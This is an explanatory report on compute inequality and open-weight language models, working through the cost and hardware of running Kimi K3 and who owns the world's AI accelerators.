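# Compute inequality and open model weights: does access to a model matter if few can afford to run it?

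## The argument about compute and open weights

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, copy and run. The companies with the most capable models mostly keep theirs private, and people who favour open weights see publishing models as a way to spread the benefits of AI beyond those companies. One objection is that downloading a model does little for people who lack the computers to run it. On this view, who gains from very capable AI will depend more on computing capacity than on access to models. The dispute is mostly about language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants.

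### Weights, training and inference

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that combines them. Developers set the weights through training, in which they run the model on enormous amounts of text, have it predict what comes next, and adjust the weights after each round so that its predictions improve slightly. Training a large model is very expensive, but the developer pays for it only once, and the resulting weights are a file that can be copied for almost nothing.

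Inference means running a trained model. The program splits the user's text into tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word, and uses the weights to calculate how probable each possible next token is. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process, so a thousand-word answer takes well over a thousand rounds. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026), a study of a popular program for running models on one's own computer, explains that the machine streams the weights from memory to the processor for every token, and that on personal machines this transfer often limits speed more than the arithmetic does.

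Anyone who runs a model therefore needs hardware with enough memory to hold the weights and enough speed for the intended use. Below the memory threshold, the model either fails to run or runs very slowly. Speed has no such threshold, because the amount needed rises with the number of users, the length of the answers and the difficulty of the tasks. Much of the confusion in the debate comes from treating these two needs as one.

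Compute is computing capacity, in hardware or hardware time, used for training or inference. Most of it comes from accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of AI models, of which Nvidia's data-centre GPUs are the best known. A frontier-scale model is about as large, and as costly to serve, as the most capable models of its time. *The Machine Learning Community Must Treat Compute Inequality as a First-Class Research Problem* (2026), a position paper for an academic conference, defines compute inequality as systematic disparities in who can get modern computing capacity for machine learning, and at what cost. The paper is about researchers, but its definition applies to everyone else too.

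### Three ways to use a model

The most familiar way to provide access to a model is a closed service. The developer keeps the weights, runs the model in a data centre and sends back the output, and the customer pays by subscription or by the token. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for grading access to AI by capability, notes that the developer can monitor and cap usage, revoke a customer's access, change the safeguards or discontinue the model.

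With open weights, a company known as a host can download a model, run it on its own or rented accelerators and charge customers by the token. For the customer, this feels much like using a closed service, with many of the same conditions, such as rate limits and the host's choice of which models to offer. But several hosts can sell the same model, so a customer who dislikes one host's price or terms can switch to another.

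The remaining way is self-hosting, which means running the model on hardware that one owns, or rents and controls, such as a laptop or a rented rack of accelerators. Once somebody has downloaded the weights, the developer loses all of those controls over that copy, and the new holder can train it further on private data, shrink it, remove its safeguards or pass it on. *MAIAM* treats this as the danger of releasing frontier models, but it is also what attracts users. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of a Reddit forum for people who run models themselves, found that they value working offline, keeping sensitive data on their own machines and avoiding silent updates that change how a system behaves. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander writes that open weights are the only way an AI can "truly be the user's property".

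### The premises

An input is the binding constraint on a result when its shortage limits the result, so that more of the other inputs changes little. A bakery with one oven and a full flour store gains nothing from more flour. In the argument about compute, the weights are the flour:

1. Running a frontier-scale model takes hardware that few people or organisations can own.
2. A small number of companies hold most of that hardware.
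3. Whoever has more compute gets more work, and better work, out of the same model.
4. How much power AI gives a person or organisation depends on how much of it they can run compared with others.
5. Therefore releasing the weights leaves the inequality in power standing.

Premise 1 depends on the memory threshold and the price of hardware that meets it. Premise 2 is a claim about a market, usually explained by cost. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes fixed costs so high that they favour firms able to finance large projects internally or reserve scarce capacity years ahead. It also describes a loop in which compute leads to better models, better models attract customers, and revenue from those customers pays for more compute.

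Premise 3 is obvious in part, since twice as many machines can run twice as many copies of a model and do twice as much work. It is less obvious that the work also gets better. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) attributes much of the recent improvement in AI to letting models use more computing power on intermediate steps before they give a final answer, with the largest gains on hard reasoning in mathematics, software and science. An operator can also have the model attempt a task many times and keep the best result, or set several copies to work on its parts. People on both sides of the dispute accept that more compute improves the work. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, Mark Zuckerberg, who wants highly capable AI in everyone's hands, expects defenders against crime to get more intelligence "from the same models" because they will have more compute.

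Premise 4 moves the argument from machines to people, and it is true of some aims and false of others. Someone who uses a model to learn Portuguese loses nothing when a bank runs a million copies of it, but a small trader who uses the model to bet against that bank may lose everything. So even if the other premises are always true, the conclusion holds only where people compete. How much of life is competitive is a question about society that facts about chips can't settle.

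The argument depends more on premises 3 and 4 than the attention paid to hardware prices would suggest. If memory became so cheap that every household could hold a frontier-scale model, premise 1 would be false, but a company running a hundred thousand copies would still far outdo a household running one. If instead hardware stayed scarce but extra compute added nothing beyond a decent answer, the scarcity would be an inconvenience that a rented service could mostly remove.

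Someone can also accept all four premises and still think that releasing weights is a clear improvement. When a developer withholds its weights, outsiders have unequal access to the model as well as unequal compute, and release removes the inequality of access.

### Where the compute side comes from

*Open (For Business)* (2023) is the best-known statement of the compute side of the argument. In it, Widder, West and Whittaker reduce what people expect from openness to transparency, reusability and extensibility, meaning that outsiders can inspect a system, reuse it and build on it. They then go through the resources an AI system needs, including software frameworks, compute, data and labour, and examine which of them can actually be opened up.

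Releasing a model's code and weights does not give people the hardware to run it. Widder and colleagues argue that this limits the reuse of even the most open systems, because serving a large model to many people is expensive and inference can cost far more than training. They add that most training code runs on CUDA, Nvidia's proprietary system, which works only with Nvidia's chips, so code that anyone may read is still tied to one firm's hardware. They call openness necessary but not sufficient for a level playing field.

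Widder and colleagues had thin evidence on running costs, as they partly admit. The companies keep the figures private, so the paper relies on estimates by outside analysts, one of which it describes as an "armchair estimate". The paper also dates from August 2023, early in the history of open-weight language models. Its argument differs somewhat from the one above, because Widder and colleagues care mainly about market power, meaning who can build AI and sell it at scale. When they describe compute as out of reach, they set aside "individual tinkering" and companies' in-house use. Premise 4, that users with much compute beat users with little, extends their case and needs separate support.

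Later writers have mostly focused on who can build models. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that a developer who releases weights but keeps the data and compute shares an artifact but not "the capacity to produce or contest it". Open Future's *AI and the Commons* (2024), a response from an organisation sympathetic to openness, agrees that openness alone is not a complete solution and calls for investment in public digital infrastructure.

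In *All Watched Over* (July 2026), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, compares the development of AI with that of the personal computer. In the 1960s computers were huge machines from companies such as IBM, and much of the political left hated them as instruments of the military. A group of Californian hobbyists thought computers could free people instead, provided they became small and cheap, as they did with the Apple II and the personal computer. Barak sees AI moving in the opposite direction. Models improve predictably with more compute and data, a pattern known as scaling laws, so developers build larger systems in ever larger data centres. He thinks the few parties able to afford such systems may capture all the economic value the systems generate.

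Barak worries that concentrated power could be the default, but he insists that people, institutions and legislators can choose otherwise. He counts American weakness in open-weight models among the bad signs for decentralisation. So he holds something close to premises 1 and 2 without concluding that open weights are irrelevant.

His comparison also needs qualifying, because computers of roughly fixed ability shrank while the largest computers of each later decade kept growing. Language models could follow both trends, with a given level of ability moving onto smaller machines while the best models move onto larger ones. People would then be able to run a useful model on their own machine, much as they gained computers of their own in the 1970s, but they still could not match the largest operator.

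### Four claims that people run together

"Few can afford to run it" can mean at least four things. Take a small law firm.

The firm may be unable to run the model at all because no machine in the office has enough memory. This follows from premise 1 if the firm insists on using its own hardware. The lawyers could avoid the problem by renting hardware instead.

The firm may instead be able to run the model only a little, with one slow assistant or a monthly budget that runs out by the tenth. In a blog post replying to Meta's essay and also titled *The Future is for Everyone*, Daly complains that Zuckerberg uses the word "access" for both a free assistant that plans weekend recipes and the compute it takes to discover drugs or litigate a major case. Only the second gives what Daly calls meaningful capacity.

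Dependence is a separate complaint. Even a firm that can rent all the inference it wants at a good price depends on whoever owns the machines, who can raise the price, change the terms or drop the customer. Premise 2 matters most here, and open weights help more than the compute side tends to allow, since the firm can change hosts or keep a copy in the office. *Open AI in the Wild* describes open models as tools for autonomy under constraint. But Lee and colleagues found that people who run models on their own devices still rely on chip makers, on the volunteers and companies that maintain the software, and on Hugging Face, the main site that distributes the files.

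Finally, the firm may have a good model, plenty of capacity and its own hardware, and still lose because the other side's lawyers use a hundred times as much compute. This claim depends on premises 3 and 4 and hardly at all on the other two.

In practice, one claim can hold where another does not. A student running a model on a laptop is independent but short of computing capacity, while a start-up using a hosted service has the capacity but depends on its host. Evidence against one claim therefore does not weaken the others. Even a steep fall in token prices, for example, does not show whether the law firm's supplier will still serve it next year.

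### The reply in outline

People who think the gap will narrow point to several developments, and these bear on different premises.

One reply to premise 1 is that many users do not need a frontier-scale model. Developers make smaller models partly by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually larger, one. Engineers can also store the weights with fewer bits (quantisation), which saves memory but reduces accuracy somewhat. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that countries and organisations without GPUs can download small versions that fit conventional servers and adapt them locally, "partially bypassing" the hardware barrier. Premise 1 is strictly unaffected, because it concerns frontier-scale models, but the reply succeeds to the extent that small models can do the work users need.

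Distillation is also used to keep open models close to closed ones. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes many makers of open models as "compute-poor" compared with the leading companies and considers whether distillation and talent can make up the difference. If they can, that would remove an inequality that the five-step argument does not cover, because it assumes that everybody already has the same model.

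Competition among hosts weakens premise 2 without contradicting it. A few companies may own the accelerators, but they have less power over customers if many sellers offer the same open model. Lee and colleagues accept the finding of Nagle and others that open models can make inference cheaper and increase competition among its providers, but add that these gains depend on infrastructure that few actors control.

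The most popular reply to the argument is that inference is getting cheaper, and it is also the hardest to match to a premise. *The Open-Weight Paradox* raises the possibility that the compute divide is temporary, as with other capital-intensive technologies that began with a few producers and then became commodities, and finds partial support for this in past prices. Falling prices ease the shortage of capacity and may in time make premise 1 false, but they fall for everyone. If the law firm and its rival both get ten times as many tokens for their money, the rival still has a hundred times as many as the firm. Cheaper inference closes that gap only if extra compute brings less and less improvement, until more of it barely helps either side. That claim denies premise 3, and it needs evidence about returns to compute, which price data don't provide.

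Premise 4 attracts fewer direct replies. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) comes nearest to one. It calls training compute the binding constraint on what open-weight models can achieve for democracy, but expects that shortage to end within about two decades. It expects a lasting scarcity of legitimate institutions and of the capacity to integrate what AI produces, "which no amount of compute investment can buy". If that is right, a lead in compute gives an organisation power only if the organisation can integrate the output, and the companies with the most accelerators may not be the ones that can.

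## What it takes to run a frontier-scale open model

The argument's first premise is that running a frontier-scale model takes hardware few people can own. Kimi K3 is a good test case. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released the model's weights in late July 2026 under its own licence. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, the usual measure of a model's size. At its release, Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) called it the largest open-weight model to date and reported that it ranked third on an independent intelligence index, behind two closed models.

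K3 appears to have remained the largest open model. Meta's Muse Spark Open, which Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026) covered in October, has 816 billion parameters. Mistral's Large 4 has about a trillion, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026). Alibaba announced an open model with 2.4 trillion parameters in July, and *MiniMax plans China's biggest AI model, and will open-source it* (Constantin, 2026) reports plans for one with 2.7 trillion. Both would be slightly smaller than K3.

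### Loading the weights

Before a model can produce anything, its operator has to copy the weights from disk into memory. The space they take follows from a simple formula:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

At 16 bits per weight, a common precision for training, K3 would need 5.6 terabytes (TB). Quantisation shrinks this by rounding each weight to fewer bits, and at 4 bits the formula gives 1.4 TB. Moonshot limited the loss of accuracy by simulating 4-bit weights late in training, so that the model adapted to the rounding. Someone else could compress K3 further, to 2 bits per weight and 700 GB, but the model has not been trained to adapt to 2-bit rounding.

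The files that Moonshot published take up 1.56 TB, more than the formula gives for 4 bits per parameter. In *Day 0 Kimi-K3 Inference Deployment*, the chip maker AMD (2026) added up the sizes of the nearly 500,000 blocks of numbers in the files. The 4-bit part comes to 1,446 GB, including scaling factors that the format needs. The other 114 GB is for parts that Moonshot left at higher precision. The research firm SemiAnalysis lists these as the attention layers, the image encoder and several smaller components. K3 therefore averages about 4.5 bits per parameter.

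That 160 GB difference determines which machines can run it. A standard AI server holds eight accelerators, each with its own fast memory. Nvidia's B200 has 192 GB, so eight of them have 1,536 GB, about 25 GB less than the weights need. Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026), a guide from a company that rents out GPUs, warns that such a server runs out of memory most of the way through loading.

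The real shortfall is larger, because each accelerator also needs its own copy of some small components. AMD calculates that K3 takes up about 205 GB on each of eight accelerators. That is too much for a B200, but it fits on Nvidia's B300 or AMD's MI355X, which have 288 GB each. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, gives the minimum as one server with eight B300s or two servers with eight B200s each.

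Getting K3 running on rented machines also takes time. Spheron allows about 50 minutes, most of it for downloading the files. Repeating this for each question would be impractical, so an operator keeps the weights in memory and pays for the hardware between questions too.

### Reading the prompt

Once the weights are loaded, the accelerators process the user's prompt, many tokens at a time. Most prompts take little time, but people who use models as agents, for example to work through a large codebase, may send hundreds of thousands of tokens. *Kimi K3 from day zero*, by Umans, a small host that started serving K3 on its release day, describes a test with a prompt of just over a million tokens, about the most K3 accepts. The first token of the answer appeared after 151 seconds. A follow-up question in the same conversation took 2 seconds, because the servers had kept their intermediate results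 from the first prompt.

Engineers call those stored results the KV cache. Without it, the model would have to reprocess the whole conversation for every new token. In most models the cache grows with every token in the conversation, but in K3 it grows in only 24 of the 93 layers, each of which stores 576 numbers per token. At one byte per number, a million-token conversation needs 14.5 GB.

The other 69 layers keep a fixed-size summary, which the model updates as it reads. If all 93 layers stored data for every token, the conversation would need nearly four times as much memory.

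AMD's setup puts a full copy of the working memory on each of the eight accelerators, 116 GB in all. Even so, the weights and one maximum-length conversation fill only about 71% of an MI355X's memory.

Running the model becomes harder when many people use it at once. Umans first ran K3 on two B200 servers, the fewest that can hold it. This setup could safely handle only two long agent sessions at once, and when Umans tried four, they stopped making progress. Another serving program split each conversation's memory across all sixteen accelerators, which gave the same hardware room for 22.7 million tokens of conversation, enough for about 150 sessions of 150,000 tokens.

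### Producing the answer

Once the model starts writing its answer, the transfer of weights from memory for each token sets a ceiling on its speed:

top speed for one user = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data that a processor can fetch from memory each second. AMD lists 8 TB a second for one MI355X, so eight have a combined bandwidth of 64 TB a second. If every token used all of K3's weights, the eight processors could generate at most about 41 tokens a second.

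K3 needs far less than that because it is a mixture of experts. In nearly every layer, most of the weights belong to 896 blocks called experts, and a small component called a router picks 16 of them for each token. Moonshot's *Kimi K3* model card on Hugging Face and the technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), both give 104 billion active parameters per token, less than 4% of the total. This reduces the reading and arithmetic for each token, but all the experts still have to stay in memory because the next token may need any of them.

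AMD's breakdown implies that each token uses roughly 137 GB of weights, more than the 52 GB that 104 billion parameters would take up at 4 bits each. The 16 chosen experts account for only about 26 GB. The other 111 GB or so comes from parts that every token uses, such as the attention layers, which Moonshot stores mostly at 16 bits. Early descriptions missed these shared parts. For example, *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, an explainer from DeepLearning.AI, estimated 50 billion active parameters, which is about what the 16 experts contribute on their own.

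If the model reads 137 GB per token, eight MI355Xs can generate at most about 470 tokens a second. Measured speeds are much lower. The vLLM team got 111 tokens a second for a single user on eight of Nvidia's GB300s, and 118 on sixteen. Doubling the bandwidth made the model only 6% faster, so something else was limiting its speed. A likely cause is communication between the accelerators, which split the work of each layer and must exchange results before starting the next.

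Operators can beat these speeds with speculative decoding. A small, fast model predicts the next several tokens, and K3 checks them all in one pass and keeps those it accepts. With predictions of up to seven tokens, vLLM reached 331 tokens a second on eight accelerators. The gain depends on how predictable the text is. K3 accepted an average of 4.7 predicted tokens per pass on coding and similar tasks but only 2.6 on creative writing.

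Old accelerators can have plenty of memory and still be very slow. Spheron's guide covers a cluster of 32 Nvidia H100s, an older chip, with 2,560 GB of memory in total. One such cluster produced 5.8 tokens a second for one user, and a combined 14 tokens a second for four users. H100s have no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic, so they must convert each weight to 16 bits before using it.

### Running K3 from ordinary server memory

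Ordinary server memory is much cheaper than accelerator memory, but also much slower. It suits mixture-of-experts models fairly well, because the machine has to store all the weights but reads only a small fraction of them for each token.

*Hosting 3T-Class MoEs on Recycled Hardware*, a user's post on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page, proposes running K3 on an old two-processor server with 1,536 GB of memory and two used Nvidia V100 accelerators of 32 GB each. The user estimates that the machine would cost $6,230 to $9,150 and generate 3 to 6 tokens a second, about as fast as a person reads.

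The post gives the server's memory bandwidth as 300 to 340 GB a second. If K3 ran entirely from that memory in its published form, its maximum speed would be a little over 2 tokens a second. Compressing all the weights to 4 bits would raise the maximum to about 6.

The post instead proposes keeping the experts in server memory and everything else on the accelerators. The server would read only 26 GB per token, which on its own would allow about 12 tokens a second. But the rest of K3 takes up about 111 GB and the two V100s have only 64 GB between them, so it would fit only if compressed to about 8 bits. The post's estimate of 3 to 6 tokens a second is possible, but the user had not yet built the machine.

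Several people who replied said the prices were far too low. One put a second-hand 128 GB memory module at about $1,800. The machine would need twelve, which would bring its total cost to around $24,000.

Another had a similar server and measured its speed on DeepSeek V4 Flash, a smaller model, compressed to 2 bits. The server wrote about 15 tokens a second using only its processors, and more than 30 with two gaming graphics cards. But the processors alone read prompts at only about 50 tokens a second, so a prompt of 100,000 tokens takes more than half an hour.

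K3 also writes out its reasoning before every answer, which adds to the wait. Suppose it writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning for a hard question. At 2.3 tokens a second, the user waits 72 minutes before the answer begins. On vLLM's eight GB300s, the wait is 90 seconds.

### Serving many users at once

All the top speeds so far are for one user, and serving one user wastes most of a machine's capacity. An accelerator can apply each weight it fetches from memory to many users' tokens before fetching the next. Running several users' requests together is called batching.

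In a mixture-of-experts model, the data read per token falls more slowly as users are added, because their tokens go to different experts. If the router spreads tokens evenly, a pass serving 64 users would use about 68% of the experts and read about 1,100 GB, or 17 GB per token instead of 137 GB for a single user. With a thousand users, each pass would read nearly the whole model, but only about 1.6 GB per token. By then, arithmetic and the users' working memory would probably limit the speed instead.

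Openzeka (2026), a Turkish distributor of Nvidia's products, tested K3 on a single server with eight B300s:

| Simultaneous users | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 101 |
| 4 | 73 | 293 |
| 16 | 44 | 703 |
| 64 | 27 | 1,759 |

With 64 users the server did more than 17 times as much work as with one, and each user still got text faster than most people can read it. But Openzeka used prompts and answers of only 128 tokens, so its test overstates how well the server would perform in normal use. Umans tested the same kind of server with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000. Total throughput was 552 tokens a second with 16 users and about 900 under a heavier load.

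A private machine and a busy one also need different settings. Openzeka found that speculative decoding nearly doubled the speed for one user but cut total output for 64 users from 1,759 tokens a second to 717. A single user leaves the accelerators partly idle, so they have spare capacity to check guessed tokens that turn out wrong, but on a busy server that work takes time away from other people's requests.

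Batching also helps to explain why Moonshot's launch post recommends running K3 on 64 or more accelerators joined by fast links, even though eight can hold it. A larger cluster can serve more users at once, so each expert has more tokens to process in each pass. With 64 accelerators, each holds 14 of the 896 experts in a layer. The links must be fast because, in nearly every layer, each token's data has to travel to the accelerators that hold its experts. The extra accelerators also provide memory for long conversations and spare capacity in case one fails.

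Few operators need to go that far. Nvidia's recipes for K3 use 16 or 32 accelerators, depending on the chip. Umans recommends four B300 servers, with 32 accelerators in all, where some servers process prompts and the others generate answers. It tested half of this arrangement, with one server for each job, and reached 1,163 tokens a second with 64 users. Each user got at least 32 tokens a second.

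Even if a household could buy a B300 server, the server would work best when dozens of people use it at once.

### What a private machine costs per token

In November 2026 Spheron charged $53.92 an hour for a server with eight B300s, a cheaper rate under which it can take the machine back without notice. Renting one all month costs about $39,400. Spheron also tested K3.1 Pro, an update whose files are the same size as K3's, and measured 2,073 output tokens a second with 64 requests at once. At that speed, the rent is $7.22 per million output tokens. Spheron sells this service, so its test may be favourable.

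Nobody keeps a private server busy all the time, and the rent is the same when it is idle. So the cost per token is the full-speed cost divided by the share of the machine's capacity in use. The table applies this to Spheron's test and to Umans' highest total throughput for one B300 server, about 900 tokens a second with 8,000-token prompts. The bottom row gives Moonshot's list price for the same work.

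| Share of capacity in use | Cost per million output tokens, Spheron's test | Cost per million output tokens, Umans' test |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $144 | $330 |
| 50% | $14.45 | $33 |
| 90% | $8.03 | $18.35 |
| Moonshot's list price | $15 | $39.60 |

Moonshot charges $15 per million tokens that K3 writes and $3 per million that it reads. The first column leaves out the charge for reading. In Umans' test, K3 read about eight tokens for each one it wrote, so including that charge raises the price to $39.60 per million tokens written.

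Renting a server becomes cheaper than paying Moonshot at about 48% use in Spheron's test and 42% in Umans'. Umans' figure assumes every customer accepts the slower speeds of a fully loaded machine. If Umans limits the server to 16 users for faster answers, the break-even point rises to 69%.

Repeated prompts complicate the comparison because they lower the cost of both Moonshot's service and a private server. Moonshot charges only $0.30 per million tokens for any part of a prompt that K3 has already processed, and it reports that more than 90% of input tokens in coding work qualify. A private server would also do less work on those tokens.

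A law firm with fifty lawyers, each of whom has K3 write 100,000 tokens every working day, would need about 105 million output tokens a month, less than 2% of what the server produced in Spheron's test. At list price, that costs about $1,600, or roughly $4,100 if K3 reads eight tokens for each one it writes. A rented server costs $39,400 if it runs all month and about $9,000 if it is rented only for office hours. The firm might pay that to keep its clients' files on a machine it controls, but it would not save money.

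Buying the server changes the cost less than one might expect. The owner pays up front and spreads the price over the machine's life, but idle hours still cost as much as busy ones. The old V100 server is a partial exception because it's cheap enough that a patient user can afford to leave it idle.

The price of hardware matters as much as how busy it is. Spheron's rate is $6.74 an hour for each accelerator. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300*, a benchmark from August 2026, uses rates from $3.00 for ordinary customers down to $2.26 for the largest cloud companies. The break-even utilization in Spheron's test falls from 48% to 21% at $3.00, and to 16% at $2.26. Some of the difference in rates may come from the three months between the two sets of prices, or from rental terms.

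SemiAnalysis also gives a cost of $0.10 per million tokens for a cloud company running K3 on coding work, at 50 tokens a second for each user. That figure covers both the tokens K3 reads and those it writes. Most tokens in coding work are prompt text, much of it repeated, so the figure is not comparable with the $15 output price. But even Moonshot's lowest price, for tokens K3 has already read, is $0.30 per million. A company with enough customers to fill its machines can therefore run K3 for a third of the lowest price the law firm would pay.

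## Who owns the computing capacity

Most of the world's AI compute belongs to the companies best placed to find enough customers to keep it in use. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google is the largest owner, with around 25% of all the compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*. About three quarters of Google's share comes from TPUs, chips it designs itself, while the other four companies mainly use Nvidia's chips.

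### Counting the chips

No public register lists who owns which chips, so Epoch AI estimates ownership from sales. It uses company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports to estimate how many accelerators each chipmaker has delivered, then divides them among the buyers. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch relies on analysts to split that half between named companies, and checks the split against each company's spending on buildings and equipment.

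Epoch AI adds up different chips by converting them into H100 equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100. One of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3. The estimates are rough. *AI Chip Sales* gives 90% intervals that mostly span a factor of two, and the ownership figures leave out smuggled chips and assign a significant minority of the total to "Other". The combined share of the five companies is probably more reliable than any one company's share, because Nvidia's disclosures cover its largest customers as a group.

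The H100 figures measure peak arithmetic, which is a poor guide to how fast a chip runs a large model. Epoch now also publishes an index of how many long, agent-style requests a chip can serve at once, which takes account of memory and the links between chips. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity on this index grew 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026, against 2.6 times for peak arithmetic. Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips, which include the B200 and B300, supply about 73% of the inference capacity but only half of the peak arithmetic, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Companies that bought Blackwell chips early therefore hold more of the useful capacity than the H100 figures suggest. However, when Epoch tested the index on Kimi K3, Nvidia's GB300 achieved only about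 half the predicted throughput.

### Owning, renting and using

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware that they use. OpenAI rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Epoch credits those chips to the cloud companies in its ownership figures, and it estimates use separately. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these figures for December 2025, covering research, training and inference:

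| Developer | Compute used, H100 equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI's figure is among the better ones because the company has disclosed its capacity in units of electrical power. The intervals for Google and Meta are wide because neither company discloses how it divides its chips between its AI lab and everything else.

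Together the five developers used about 6 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably goes elsewhere. Google and Meta use a lot of it to choose advertisements and recommend posts, and the cloud companies rent chips to thousands of other customers. Because the 71% covers all AI hardware, the share of the hardware that runs chatbots and agents could be quite different.

Owners and users also overlap in odd ways. Anthropic uses Colossus 1, a data centre owned by its competitor SpaceXAI. Microsoft rents chips from smaller cloud companies and rents them out to its own customers. Meta owns an enormous fleet of chips and has no cloud business, but it still rents from Google and CoreWeave.

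A developer with a contract for a whole data center campus can use it much as an owner would until the contract ends. A small firm that rents one server by the hour has less secure access, particularly at the cheap rates that let the provider take the machine back without notice. Premise 2 of the argument, that a small number of companies hold most of the hardware, is true of ownership. The list of companies that use most of the hardware is different, but not much longer.

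### What the companies spend and build

Capital spending figures are more recent than chip counts. The same five companies spent $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, up from $140.6 billion in the quarter before, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected $770 billion for the whole year and more than $1 trillion for 2027. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), a market commentary, reports a similar Goldman Sachs projection of $764 billion, compared with about $102 billion for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance. These totals come from the companies' financial reports or projections based on them, but they include spending on things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

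Developers that rent computing capacity are also spending heavily. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

Satellite images show where some of the money goes. Epoch's researchers look for cooling equipment in the images and read building permits and company statements. Where they know which chips a site has, they multiply the number of chips by the power that each one's server draws, which is more accurate than judging from the cooling. Epoch AI listed these as the largest sites at the end of November 2026:

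| Data centre | Owner | Power for computing, MW | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, used by Anthropic | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, used by OpenAI | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

Colossus 2 alone has nearly as much compute as OpenAI used for everything a year earlier. Epoch AI says about one in five of its estimates is wrong by more than a factor of 1.4. The estimates also change quickly. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on 6 November, still ranked Colossus 2 second at 946 MW. Microsoft plans a site in Wisconsin with 2,263 MW by 2028.

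The 99 sites on the full list have 15.7 gigawatts of computing power, but the list is far from complete. In September, when the list had 86 sites, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated that it covered 44% of the world's AI compute.

### An equal share for everyone

Suppose that everybody in the world had the same claim on this hardware. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) makes it possible to work out how much each person would get. Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimated how many tokens the world's newest Nvidia chips could produce if they all ran one open model. Their estimate, and the division by population, depend on these assumptions:

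- The hardware consists of the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, in racks of 72. These make up roughly 40% of the world's AI compute by peak arithmetic, and the calculation ignores the rest.
- Every chip runs inference all day, with none used for training or advertising.
- The model is Kimi K2.6, which has a trillion parameters, uses 32 billion of them per token and stores them at 4 bits each.
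- Each request produces 1,000 tokens of output, at 35 tokens a second or faster. The prompt is 8,000, 25,000 or 128,000 tokens long, and the model processes all of it from scratch.
- Operators use speculative decoding and fill the racks with as many simultaneous users as is efficient.
- The chips reach 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory bandwidth, and lose 5 milliseconds per step. Emberson and Sevilla fitted these values to 111 real tests of a nearly identical model.
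- There are 8.2 billion people, and their requests arrive evenly around the clock.

| Prompt length, tokens | World output per second, end of 2025 | Output per person per day | The same a year later, at Epoch's growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 211,000 | 716,000 |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 63,000 | 215,000 |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 5,300 | 18,000 |

The last column assumes that capacity grew 3.4 times in 2026, the rate that Emberson and Sevilla found for a fixed model.

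At the end of 2025, an equal share would have given each person about 200 answers a day to fairly short prompts, which is more than most people would want. But with prompts of 128,000 tokens, which are common when an agent works on a large codebase, each person could have had only five. The middle row matches the average coding request, and an equal share in that row is far less than heavy users already consume. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, which Emberson and Sevilla convert to about a million output tokens per employee per day, roughly fifteen times an equal share.

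Counting the older chips would raise the share, and so would reusing work on repeated prompts, which make up most of the input in coding. Other assumptions make the share too large. OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training in 2025, and if the whole industry did the same, the share would fall by about half. K3 uses about three times as many parameters per token as K2.6, so for short prompts, where arithmetic is the limit, the share would probably be about a third as large with K3. The same hardware could generate many more tokens with a smaller model. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper estimate of nearly 2 billion AI agents running at once in the near future, about one for every four people, but only if they run on cheap models.

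Emberson and Sevilla also compared the supply with demand. Google said it was processing 1.2 billion tokens a second, most of them probably input, and the research group Exponential View estimated the total for all providers at about 5 billion. The Blackwell chips could have processed that many with a K2.6-sized model, except when prompts were long. On these figures, there was no general shortage of computing capacity at the end of 2025.

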